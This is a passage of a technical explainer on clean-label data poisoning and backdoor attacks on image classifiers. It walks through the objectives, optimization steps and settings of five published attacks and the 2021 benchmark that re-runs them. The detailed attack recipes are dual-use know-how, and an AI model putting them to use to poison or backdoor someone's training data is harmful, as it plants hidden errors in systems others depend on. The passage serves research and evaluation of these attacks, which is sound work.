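# How data poisoning success rates fall when published attacks are re-run under standard training

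## What poisoning attacks do and how their success is counted

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds some training examples, the developers unknowingly train a machine-learning model on them, and the model then makes errors the attacker chose. The first known case, in 2006, was an attack on software that generated detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Most later research concerns image classifiers, and many of those papers report that a small share of altered images is enough for the attack to succeed most of the time.

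An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". Developers build it by supervised training. They collect correctly labeled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs agree with those labels. The loss measures the disagreement, and is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each small batch of images, the algorithm uses the gradient of the loss to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run can take hundreds of epochs. Developers then measure accuracy on test images not used in training.

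The weights depend on the training images, so anyone who controls some of the images can influence the weights. Getting that control need not be hard. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million. Both come from the web, often from unknown sources, and are too large for anyone to check properly.

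### Attacker and victim

A poison is a training example that the attacker has altered, and its base image is the clean image the attacker started from. The victim is the party that trains a model on data containing poisons, or the model itself. The attacker controls a small part of the training set, while the victim controls everything else, including the network, the training algorithm and the number of epochs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), also describes victims who hand the whole training job to an untrusted company, which can then tamper with the procedure as well as the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave that case out because attacks that modify only data are by far the most common in the literature.

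Some poisoning attacks are meant to ruin a model's overall accuracy. The attacks covered here preserve overall accuracy but cause a specific error in one of two ways.

A triggerless targeted attack causes the victim model to misclassify one chosen, unaltered test image, called the target image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a security system that classifies pictures of luggage to pass one particular suitcase as safe. The attacker slightly alters a few training images, which a human reviewer inspects and labels correctly. The operators train the system, find nothing wrong on their validation data and deploy it. It behaves normally until that suitcase comes through, which it passes as safe. The attacker does nothing at that moment, but must know in advance which image the system will receive.

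A backdoor attack causes the victim model to misclassify any test image that carries a given trigger, here usually a small patch. Cinà and colleagues describe a street-sign detector that recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies any stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which stop sign it will be, but must add the trigger to the sign as well as tamper with the training data.

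The attack success rate counts different things for triggerless and backdoor attacks. In each trial of a triggerless attack, a tester chooses a target image, makes poisons for it, trains a victim model on the poisoned data and checks whether the model gives the target image the attacker's chosen label. A rate of 90% over 100 trials therefore means that 90 of 100 training runs produced the intended error. For a backdoor attack, the rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. A tester can paste the trigger onto any number of test images, so even one poisoned model yields a percentage. Ordinary test accuracy is measured separately, and a good attack of either kind barely changes it.

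### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker with no restrictions could simply put the target image into the training set with the wrong label, and the victim model would learn the error directly. Anyone checking the labels could spot such an example. Clean-label attacks are harder because every poison must have a label that looks correct to a human. For example, a poison made from a picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog".

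To enforce this, researchers usually set a perturbation limit, the largest change allowed to any pixel value of a base image. Image files store colour as values from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. In symbols, a poison $x_p$ with base image $x_b$ has to satisfy

$$\|x_p - x_b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the left side is the largest single change anywhere in the image and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The limit stands in for human eyesight and makes attacks comparable in one respect. It cannot guarantee that nobody would notice the change.

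How much a poison can achieve also depends on which layers of the network the victim trains. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. The last layer classifies that vector. In transfer learning, the victim takes a feature extractor already trained on other data, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a new last layer on their own images. This makes sense when the victim has little data. In training from scratch, the victim starts with random weights and trains every layer on the poisoned data.

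For an attacker, poisoning a model that uses a frozen feature extractor is very different from poisoning one trained from scratch. A frozen extractor is fixed before the attack, so an attacker with a copy can compute exactly where each poison will lie among the victim's feature vectors. When the victim trains from scratch, the extractor doesn't exist yet, and the poisons are part of the data that will shape it.

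An attack is white-box if the attacker made the poisons on the victim's own network or feature extractor, and black-box if they used a different one. (Vassilev and colleagues use broader definitions, in which a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker has little or none.) A fully white-box attack is impossible against a victim who trains from scratch, because the final weights do not exist when the attacker makes the poisons. At best the attacker knows the network's design, which Geiping and colleagues call a gray-box setting. Their attacker does not know the initial weights, the order of the batches or the random changes that the victim applies to images during training.

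The 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues uses three public datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but divides them among 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet* describes TinyImageNet as a shrunken subset of the much larger ImageNet collection. It has 200 classes and about 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels.

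### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker's task has a precise mathematical form. Let $F(x,\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ for an image $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss. The training set has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The attacker may add a change $\Delta_i$ to $P$ of them, and wants the target image $x_t$ to receive the label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The victim's training loss, written $T(\theta,\Delta)$, is the average of $\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)$ over all $N$ images. For a single target image, the formulation of Geiping and colleagues comes to

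$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ T(\theta,\Delta),$$

where no $\Delta_i$ may exceed the perturbation limit and $\Delta_i=0$ for every image outside the attacker's control.

On the right side, the victim trains in the ordinary way on data with changes $\Delta$, minimising the training loss, and ends up with weights $\theta(\Delta)$. On the left side, the attacker searches for changes that lead the victim to weights under which the target image gets the wrong label. The attacker can influence $\theta$ only through the images. For a backdoor attack, Cinà and colleagues replace the target image with images carrying the trigger and add the loss on clean images, so that the model stays accurate in normal use.

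Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, an optimization with another optimization inside it. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that early attacks of this type needed an exact solution to the inner problem, which is possible for simple models such as support vector machines. Their training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the attacker can find its lowest point and calculate how that point shifts when one poison changes.

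This method fails for deep networks for several reasons. Their loss is not convex, and training with different random initial weights or a different batch order ends at different weights, so $\theta(\Delta)$ has no single value for the attacker to calculate. Even at one solution, the standard calculation involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) concludes that with millions of variables, only methods based on first derivatives are feasible. It also notes that bilevel problems in general are NP-hard, even when the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. The attacker could instead differentiate through every step of the training run, but Geiping and colleagues call that intractable for deep networks.

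Attackers therefore approximate the inner problem. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced it with a limited number of training steps and traced the gradient back through those. A later attack, MetaPoison, does something similar with two steps at a time on 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, whereas a victim in the 2021 benchmark trains on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Attacks that need less computation skip the inner problem altogether. Some alter the poisons until a fixed feature extractor gives them nearly the same vector as the target image. Others take one trained network and align the gradients of the poisons with the gradient that would teach it the wrong label.

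All these shortcuts solve the attacker's problem for an assumed victim, which may differ from the real one. Matching vectors makes sense if the victim's feature extractor resembles the attacker's and does not change during training, but Cinà and colleagues warn that the poisons may map to different vectors once the victim trains every layer. Matching gradients on one trained network makes sense if the gradients in the victim's training run point in similar directions.

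### What a success rate describes

If a paper reports a success rate of 90%, that rate was measured on a victim with a particular network, training algorithm and training set size. The victim may also use data augmentation, the random crops and flips that many developers apply afresh each time an image is used. The 90% may therefore describe the attack only under that training setup, rather than the attack in general.

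A reported success rate of 90% may describe the attack itself or only the attack combined with a particular training setup. If it describes the attack, it should stay near 90% when victims make other ordinary training choices, as they will for reasons unrelated to the attack. If it describes the combination, it is still useful to a developer whose setup is public, since an attacker may copy that setup exactly. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests for this reason: they show how a system fares against the worst case. But the rate then can't be assumed to hold for other victims, and an attack with a rate of 90% in one paper need not be stronger than an attack with 70% in another, because the difference could come from the setups.

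The 2021 benchmark was designed to separate the two. Avi Schwarzschild, Micah Goldblum, Arjun Gupta, John Dickerson and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland posted it in 2020 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following year. They complained that researchers had tested attacks with identical aims under inconsistent and often unrealistic conditions, sometimes with a single set of initial weights or against a single target image, so nobody could tell how dangerous the attacks were or which was the strongest. Goldstein had co-written three of the six attacks that the benchmark scores, which makes hostility an unlikely motive but is also a reason to compare those three scores with other people's re-runs.

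Schwarzschild and colleagues also had a practical motive. They cite a survey as showing that companies are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other threats. For that survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a Microsoft study that shares its main title with the NIST taxonomy, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations and asked which single attack would affect them most. Poisoning came first with 10 answers and model stealing second with 6, while "backdoored ML", listed separately, got 4. "Significantly more afraid" is a strong reading of 10 answers out of 28, and the published counts add up to 29. The sample also contained no startups, and 22 of the organizations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care.

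It is also unclear whether the respondents had clean-label images in mind. The survey's reference example of poisoning was an attack on regression models, which predict numbers. A financial technology firm explained its worry by citing Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements from its users. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, did find that poisoning occurs in practice. But interviews could not establish how often a given attack would work on a victim who trains in the usual way.

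## The attacks under test and the conditions in which they were first reported

The 2021 benchmark scores six attacks. Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are triggerless attacks, and the second and third were each meant to fix a weakness in the one before. Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor are backdoor attacks. The sixth, Witches' Brew, aligns gradients instead of feature vectors and is covered in a later section. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose Feature Collision and Convex Polytope because they were the most cited triggerless attacks from major machine-learning conferences in the previous two years.

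Below, $x_b$, $x_p$ and $x_t$ are the base image, poison and target image as before, and $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of an image $x$. Unless marked otherwise, $\|\cdot\|$ is straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

### Feature Collision

Feature Collision produces a poison that looks like one class to a human but has almost the same feature vector as the target image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, take a base image from the class that they want the victim model to assign to the target, and compute

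$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2 .$$

The first term is small when the poison's vector is close to the target's. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, grows as the poison differs more from the base image. Because this term is a penalty rather than a limit, a pixel can change a lot if that brings the two vectors close enough together.

The computation starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The first is a gradient step that changes the pixels to bring the image's vector closer to the target's. The second averages the result with the base image, which pulls the picture back towards its original appearance. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the two vectors came within 3 units of each other, which was the smallest distance between any two training images.

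A two-dimensional example shows why this should work. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who wants a particular airplane classified as a frog. Suppose that feature vectors have only two entries, $u$ and $v$, instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. All ordinary frogs lie at $(-2,0)$ and all ordinary airplanes at $(2,0)$. Suppose also that the final layer separates the classes with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them. Without poisons, this is the vertical line $u=0$. The target, an unusual airplane outside the training set, lies at $(1.2,\,3)$, to the right of the line, so the model classifies it correctly.

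The attacker now adds one poison at $(1,3)$, labeled "frog". The old line would leave it among the airplanes, so training has to move the line. The widest gap is now around the diagonal $v=u$, so the boundary rotates by 45 degrees. The frogs and the poison lie above this diagonal and the airplanes below it, all at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. The target, with $v=3$ and $u=1.2$, is now above the line, so the model classifies it as a frog. Training doesn't prevent this because the target is not in the training set.

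In the transfer-learning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, the victim used InceptionV3, a large network already trained on other images, and trained only a new last layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The optimizer was Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The attacker had the same InceptionV3 and added a single poisoned image to the training set. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target. The success rate was also 100% with a hard limit of 2/255 in place of the penalty. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded in 57% of trials on the same task. On average, the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees, and accuracy on clean test images fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

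Shafahi and colleagues attribute this 100% success rate to the last layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), which let it fit every example, including the poison. They warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

Their other experiment used CIFAR-10 and a small version of AlexNet, an early image-classification network. The victim started from trained weights and retrained every layer for 10 more epochs, again with Adam. This is end-to-end fine-tuning, which lies between transfer learning and training from scratch. A single poison failed because training changed the early layers until the poison's vector was back among those of its own class, so the final boundary barely moved. In the two-dimensional example, the poison moves from $(1,3)$ to $(-2,0)$, the boundary returns to $u=0$, and the target is again classified as an airplane.

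Shafahi and colleagues addressed this by using 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target, called a watermark, blended in. Before the optimization, they replaced each base image $x_b$ with $0.3\,x_t+0.7\,x_b$, where $x_t$ is the target. This made it harder for the network to separate the poisons from the target, and when training moved the poisons back towards their own class, it often moved the target too. The attack caused birds to be misclassified as dogs in about 60% of 30 trials, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points because there were so few trials. For airplanes misclassified as frogs, the rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the clean model had classified least confidently.

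A 30% watermark can change a pixel value by up to 76 out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a labeler who does not know the target would be unlikely to notice the watermark, but they concede that the poisoned frog images used to attack airplane images do not always look clean.

In transfer learning, Feature Collision depends on a victim who uses the attacker's feature extractor, leaves it unchanged, and trains the last layer until it fits every example. The fine-tuning version does not require a frozen extractor, but it relies on the assumption that a short period of retraining will not separate the target from 50 watermarked poisons.

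### Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope

A poison and a target that nearly coincide for one feature extractor may be far apart for another. An attacker can try to make them collide in many networks at once, hoping that they will also collide in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* and found the requirement too strict, because each poison must match the target on hundreds or thousands of numbers in every network. The optimization then tended to add visible traces of the target to the poisons. In one example, where the attacker wanted a fish classified as a hook, the fish's tail was visible in a picture of a hook.

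Convex Polytope relaxes the requirement. The target no longer has to coincide with any poison, but only to lie among several of them. In the two-dimensional example, let the attacker place two poison frogs at $(0,3)$ and $(2,3)$. The target at $(1.2,\,3)$ lies on the segment between them, since

$$(1.2,\,3)=0.4\,(0,3)+0.6\,(2,3).$$

Any straight boundary with both poisons on the frog side also has the whole segment between them on that side, including the target. With more poisons, the segment becomes a convex polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the poisons' vectors. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the target lies inside this shape, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label gives the target the same label. This is because the region a linear classifier assigns to one label is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its points. If the target lies outside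 the polytope, some linear classifier separates it from all the poisons. This can happen even when the poisons are the target's nearest neighbours, if they all lie on one side of it.

The attacker prepares $k$ poisons using $m$ substitute networks, which stand in for the victim's. If $\phi_i$ is the feature extractor of substitute network $i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\},\{c_{ij}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2},$$

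subject to

$$c_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j}c_{ij}=1,\qquad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The fraction measures how far the target is from a weighted average of the poisons in network $i$. The division by $\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2$ keeps networks with large feature vectors from dominating the sum. Each round has three steps:

1. With the poisons fixed, find the best weights $c_{ij}$ for each network.
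2. With the weights fixed, change the poisons' pixels by one gradient step.
3. Clip every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the base image.

Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds. They also kept dropout on, randomly switching off network units so that each round used slightly different substitutes.

"Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets" tested the Convex Polytope attack on victim networks whose feature extractors had been trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each victim then trained a new last layer on 500 other images, 50 per class. Five of the 500 were poisons made from ship images, and 50 frog images served in turn as the target. The poisons could differ from the original images by at most 0.1 per pixel, or 25.5/255. The attacker used 18 substitute networks of six designs to make the poisons, which were tested on eight victims. Six victims shared a design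 with some substitutes but had different weights, while ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had designs that the attacker had not used. The success rate was close to 50% or higher for most victims, and the abstract reports "over 50% while poisoning only 1% of the training set". Feature Collision never exceeded 50% in the same comparison.

When the victim fine-tuned every layer, this version of Convex Polytope almost never succeeded. Zhu and colleagues then applied the objective to features from several depths of each network. The success rate rose above 60% for victims whose design matched a substitute, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which differed most from the substitutes.

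The mathematical guarantee holds for a victim only under two conditions. First, the target must lie among the poisons in the victim's feature space, so the victim's feature extractor must resemble the substitutes and, in the basic version, stay frozen. Second, the last layer must give every poison its assigned label. To make this second condition as likely as they could, Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim overfit its 500 images. They call such a victim "rational" because accuracy on new images often keeps improving after a network has fitted its training set.

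Bullseye Polytope keeps this geometry but changes where the target lies. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, observed that the loss in Convex Polytope reaches zero as soon as the target touches the polytope, so the optimization has no reason to bring it further inside. Two poisons at $(1.2,\,3)$ and $(3,3)$ would satisfy the objective perfectly with weights 1 and 0. If the target then lay only slightly further left in the victim's feature space, it would fall outside the segment. Bullseye Polytope therefore fixes every weight at $1/k$:

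$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The loss is now zero only when the target is at the average of the poisons. Poisons at $(0.2,\,3)$ and $(2.2,\,3)$ meet this condition and leave one unit of room on each side of the target. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine uneven sets of fixed weights, to test whether centring mattered or only fixing the weights in advance. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially against unfamiliar network designs. The change also removes the slowest step. Making the poisons for one target took 47 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope.

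Aghakhani and colleagues copied the conditions of Zhu and colleagues, and their headline results are gains over Convex Polytope. An improved version of their attack, Bullseye Polytope, averages three dropout draws per round. It succeeded 7.44 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope when the victim trained only the last layer and 26.75 points more often when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Plain Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 42.5% of cases after 800 rounds with only the last layer trained, compared with 37.25% for Convex Polytope.

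The success rate depended strongly on the conditions. Using ten poisons instead of five raised it from 42.5% to 57.75%. Lowering the pixel limit from 0.1 to 0.03 reduced it to 33%, and lowering the limit to 0.01 reduced it to 4.5%. When the substitutes and the victim's extractor shared no training images, the success rates of both attacks fell to between 20% and 25%.

The success rate also depended on the choice of images. The improved version had a 47.25% success rate at getting frogs misclassified as ships across 50 targets, and averaged 40.83% across all 90 pairs of classes, with five targets per pair. In that wider test, the frog-to-ship attack succeeded in 35 of 40 cases (87.5%) because the first five frogs happened to be far easier targets than the other 45.

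Bullseye Polytope needs the same kind of victim as Convex Polytope but tolerates a larger mismatch between networks. The problem of fitting the poisons remains, since victims gave only 84% of them the intended label when five were used. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures occurred when clean images from the target's true class lay close to the target, and that in most of those cases the victim also assigned some of the poisons to that class.

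### Clean-Label Backdoor

In the simplest backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a trigger onto training images and changes their labels to the desired one. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced this on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough for the attack to work, but most of their labels were plainly wrong. Pasting the trigger only onto images that already have the desired label avoids wrong labels, but this attack is weak. Even with 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can classify those images from their content, so learning the trigger helps it little during training.

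Clean-Label Backdoor makes the content less useful. The attacker starts with base images from the desired class and uses a separately trained network, with weights $\theta'$, to make each one harder to classify:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{\|x-x_b\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x,\theta'),\,y\big),\qquad x_p=T(\hat{x}).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger. The attacker takes 100 gradient steps that raise the loss on the correct label, keeps the change within the limit, and then adds the trigger and leaves the label alone. The trigger is now the easiest evidence for the label. Measurements during training support this explanation: the loss on the poisons was low, but rose sharply when Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from them. (They also tried a generative network that blends two classes, which was less effective.)

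The victim trained a ResNet image classifier from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and, at first, no data augmentation. The trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner. With 75 poisons, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

That experiment allowed a straight-line distance of at most 300, measured across the whole image, between the base image and its altered version before the trigger was added. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, would be about 5.4 steps out of 255 per value, though individual values could change far more.

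Turner and colleagues also tested the attack with augmentation. Crops and flips can cut off or move a trigger in one corner, and they made it essentially useless in a test on the frog class. Repeating the trigger in all four corners fixed this, and the attack then did better with augmentation than without it. They conjecture that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger. In their final version, a much fainter four-corner trigger worked with 300 or more poisons. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, using a fully visible one at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2018 manuscript of this attack, but the figures here are from the 2019 version.

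Clean-Label Backdoor does not need the victim's feature extractor, but it does depend on a trigger that survives the victim's processing of the training images, and on poisons that are also hard for the victim's network to classify without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues made the poisons with a network of a different design trained on a different dataset, the attack became weaker but still did much better than pasting triggers onto unaltered images. *Narcissus* (2022), which proposes a rival attack, therefore overstates this attack's requirements when it states that existing clean-label backdoors rely crucially on knowledge of the entire training set.

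### Hidden-Trigger Backdoor

The poisons in Clean-Label Backdoor contain the trigger, so an inspector might notice a pattern that keeps recurring. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep it out of the training set altogether. Their attack is a feature collision in which an image carrying the trigger takes the place of the target:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x}_s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

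The image $\tilde{x}_s$ comes from the class the attacker wants misclassified (the source class) and has the trigger pasted on. The base image $x_b$ comes from the class the attacker wants the victim model to predict instead. For example, a poison may look like a dog and carry the label "dog", but have nearly the same feature vector as a bird with a coloured patch. When the final layer learns to classify that vector as a dog, it should also classify other birds with the patch as dogs.

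One feature collision would cover only one bird image, so Saha and colleagues make many poisons together. In each round they draw a new set of source images, add the trigger, and pair each poison with a nearby triggered image in feature space. They then move each poison's feature vector one step towards its partner's. Because the partners change each round, the poisons spread across the region that triggered images occupy.

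In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the victim used a simplified AlexNet that the attacker also had, and trained its last layer to separate two classes, with 1,500 clean images of each. The attacker added 800 poisons, with perturbations limited to 16/255. The trigger was an 8-by-8-pixel patch in a corner, covering about 6% of the image. Over ten random pairs of classes, average accuracy on source images fell from 99.3% without the trigger to 18.2% with it, while accuracy on clean images was 97.1%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image gets the attacker's label, so the average success rate was 81.8%. The reported spread between pairs was 14 percentage points.

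Results on ImageNet were lower. On a two-class model, 100 poisons and a trigger covering less than 2% of the image reduced accuracy on triggered images to 43.7%, a success rate of 56.3%. With 1,000 classes, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 36%. An attack meant to work from any source class reached 30.7% on a 20-class model.

Hidden-Trigger Backdoor depends on the victim keeping the attacker's feature extractor frozen. Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken when the victim trained more layers, and tested this with poisons made from the output of an earlier layer of AlexNet. The success rate was 49.6% when the victim trained only the last layer and 35.4% when the victim trained the last three layers from random weights. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack is ineffective when the victim trains the whole network from scratch.

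### The original conditions side by side

The table below extends a table by Schwarzschild and colleagues that marks the conditions each original paper tried in any of its experiments. The version here adds Bullseye Polytope and gives the conditions behind each headline result. The augmentation entries for Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor follow Schwarzschild and colleagues.

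| | Feature Collision, transfer learning | Feature Collision, fine-tuning | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden-Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's network | InceptionV3 | Small AlexNet | Eight designs | Same eight designs | ResNet | Simplified AlexNet |
| Victim's data | Dogs and fish, 1,800 images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 500 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | Two CIFAR-10 classes, 3,000 images |
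| Layers trained | Last only | All, from trained weights | Last only | Last only | All, from scratch | Last only |
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam | Adam | Adam | SGD with momentum | SGD |
| Augmentation | No | No | No | As for Convex Polytope | No; tested separately | No |
| Perturbation limit | Penalty only; 2/255 in a further test | Penalty only, plus 30% watermark | 25.5/255 | 25.5/255 | Total distance of 300, plus trigger | 16/255 |
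| Poisons | 1 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 800 |
| Attacker's network | Victim's own | Victim's own, before fine-tuning | 18 substitutes | 18 substitutes | Separately trained | Victim's own |
| Trials | 1,099 targets | 30 | 50 targets per victim network | 50 targets per victim network | Each of ten classes | Ten class pairs |
| Headline success rate | 100% | About 60% | Near or above 50% for most networks | 7.44 points above Convex Polytope | Above 50% for half the classes | 81.8% |

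The two highest rates, 100% and 81.8%, both come from two-class tasks where the attacker had the victim's exact feature extractor. Those two advantages occur together, so the original results cannot show how much each contributed. Only Clean-Label Backdoor has a headline result against a victim who trained from scratch.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say that Convex Polytope and Feature Collision had never been compared "on a level playing field", because Zhu and colleagues tested Convex Polytope under a hard pixel limit but Feature Collision with only a penalty. The main results of the 2018 Feature Collision paper did use only a penalty. But the version Zhu and colleagues describe has no penalty term, and they state a limit of 0.1 for all experiments. If that limit covered both attacks, the constraint was equal, though the Feature Collision they tested was their own adaptation for many networks,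 not the 2018 original. On either account, the success rates of 100% from 2018 and roughly 50% from 2019 do not show which attack is stronger.

The benchmark paper also contradicts itself about Convex Polytope. Its text lists Convex Polytope, Feature Collision and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor as attacks that were not originally tested on black-box victims, but its table marks Convex Polytope as tested. The table is right, since Zhu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 without using either design to make the poisons. A low black-box score for Convex Polytope can therefore be compared with a published result, but the original papers on the other two attacks report no black-box rate.

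## Reproducing the published results and choosing the trials

A tester can find out what an attack depends on by changing one training condition and seeing whether the success rate falls. A fall is informative only if the tester's code works. Each attack has many settings, such as the step size and the number of rounds, and a mistake in any of them can produce weak poisons that make the attack seem fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore began by rebuilding one experiment from each of four original papers. The success rate in each rebuilt experiment is that attack's reproduced baseline. A high baseline shows that the code makes working poisons, so a later drop probably comes from the condition that the tester changed. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew have no reproduced baseline because they appear only in the final scores.

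### The four rebuilt setups

For Feature Collision, Schwarzschild and colleagues copied the fine-tuning experiment rather than the transfer-learning experiment, which had a 100% success rate. They kept the 50 watermarked poisons and the small AlexNet but retrained the victim for 20 epochs instead of 10. Their rebuilt networks classify 73.96% of clean test images correctly, close to the 74.5% that Shafahi and colleagues reported. The benchmark paper gives the learning rate, which scales each training step, as $0.001\times0.5^6=0.00015625$, but the product is 0.000015625. The smaller value is close to the original 0.0000185, so the larger value is probably a misprint.

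The rebuilt Convex Polytope setup keeps the original number of poisons, perturbation limit and last-layer training on 500 images. However, the attacker now makes the poisons using the victim's own ResNet-18, a white-box case that Zhu and colleagues did not test. The 500 images also now come from the feature extractor's training data, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept the two separate.

For Clean-Label Backdoor, the attacker makes 500 poisons with a ResNet-18 trained to withstand small pixel changes. The attacker changes each base image by up to 16/255, then pastes a 3-by-3-pixel trigger into its lower right corner. The victim trains a narrow ResNet from scratch for 100 epochs and lowers the learning rate after epochs 40 and 60. Turner and colleagues used the same schedule, training for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images and lowering the rate after 40,000 and 60,000.

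The re-run of Hidden-Trigger Backdoor keeps the original number of poisons, trigger size and perturbation limit, but the task is harder. In Saha and colleagues' two-class experiment, poisons made up 21% of the training images. The victim model in the re-run learns all ten classes from 50,000 images, so the same 800 poisons make up only 1.6%. The re-run also uses a different adaptation of AlexNet.

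| Attack | Original result | Reproduced baseline | Main differences in the rebuilt setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | About 60% of 30 trials | 92% | Longer fine-tuning; random class pairs |
| Convex Polytope | Near or above 50% for most networks | 88% | Attacker has the victim's own network |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | Above 50% for half the classes, with 75 poisons | 86% | 500 poisons |
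| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 81.8% over ten class pairs | 69% | Ten classes instead of two; smaller share of poisons |

All four attacks work in the rebuilt code, which the baselines were needed to confirm. No baseline exactly matches the original result in the table, and three are higher.

### How a trial is drawn

Each baseline comes from 100 trials. For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues picked one of ten trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights, then drew a random target image, a random base class and random base images from that class. In their error calculation, they count each trial as one success or failure, even for backdoor attacks. The 86% and 69% are therefore percentages of trials that succeeded, whereas the original backdoor papers tested the trigger on many images per model.

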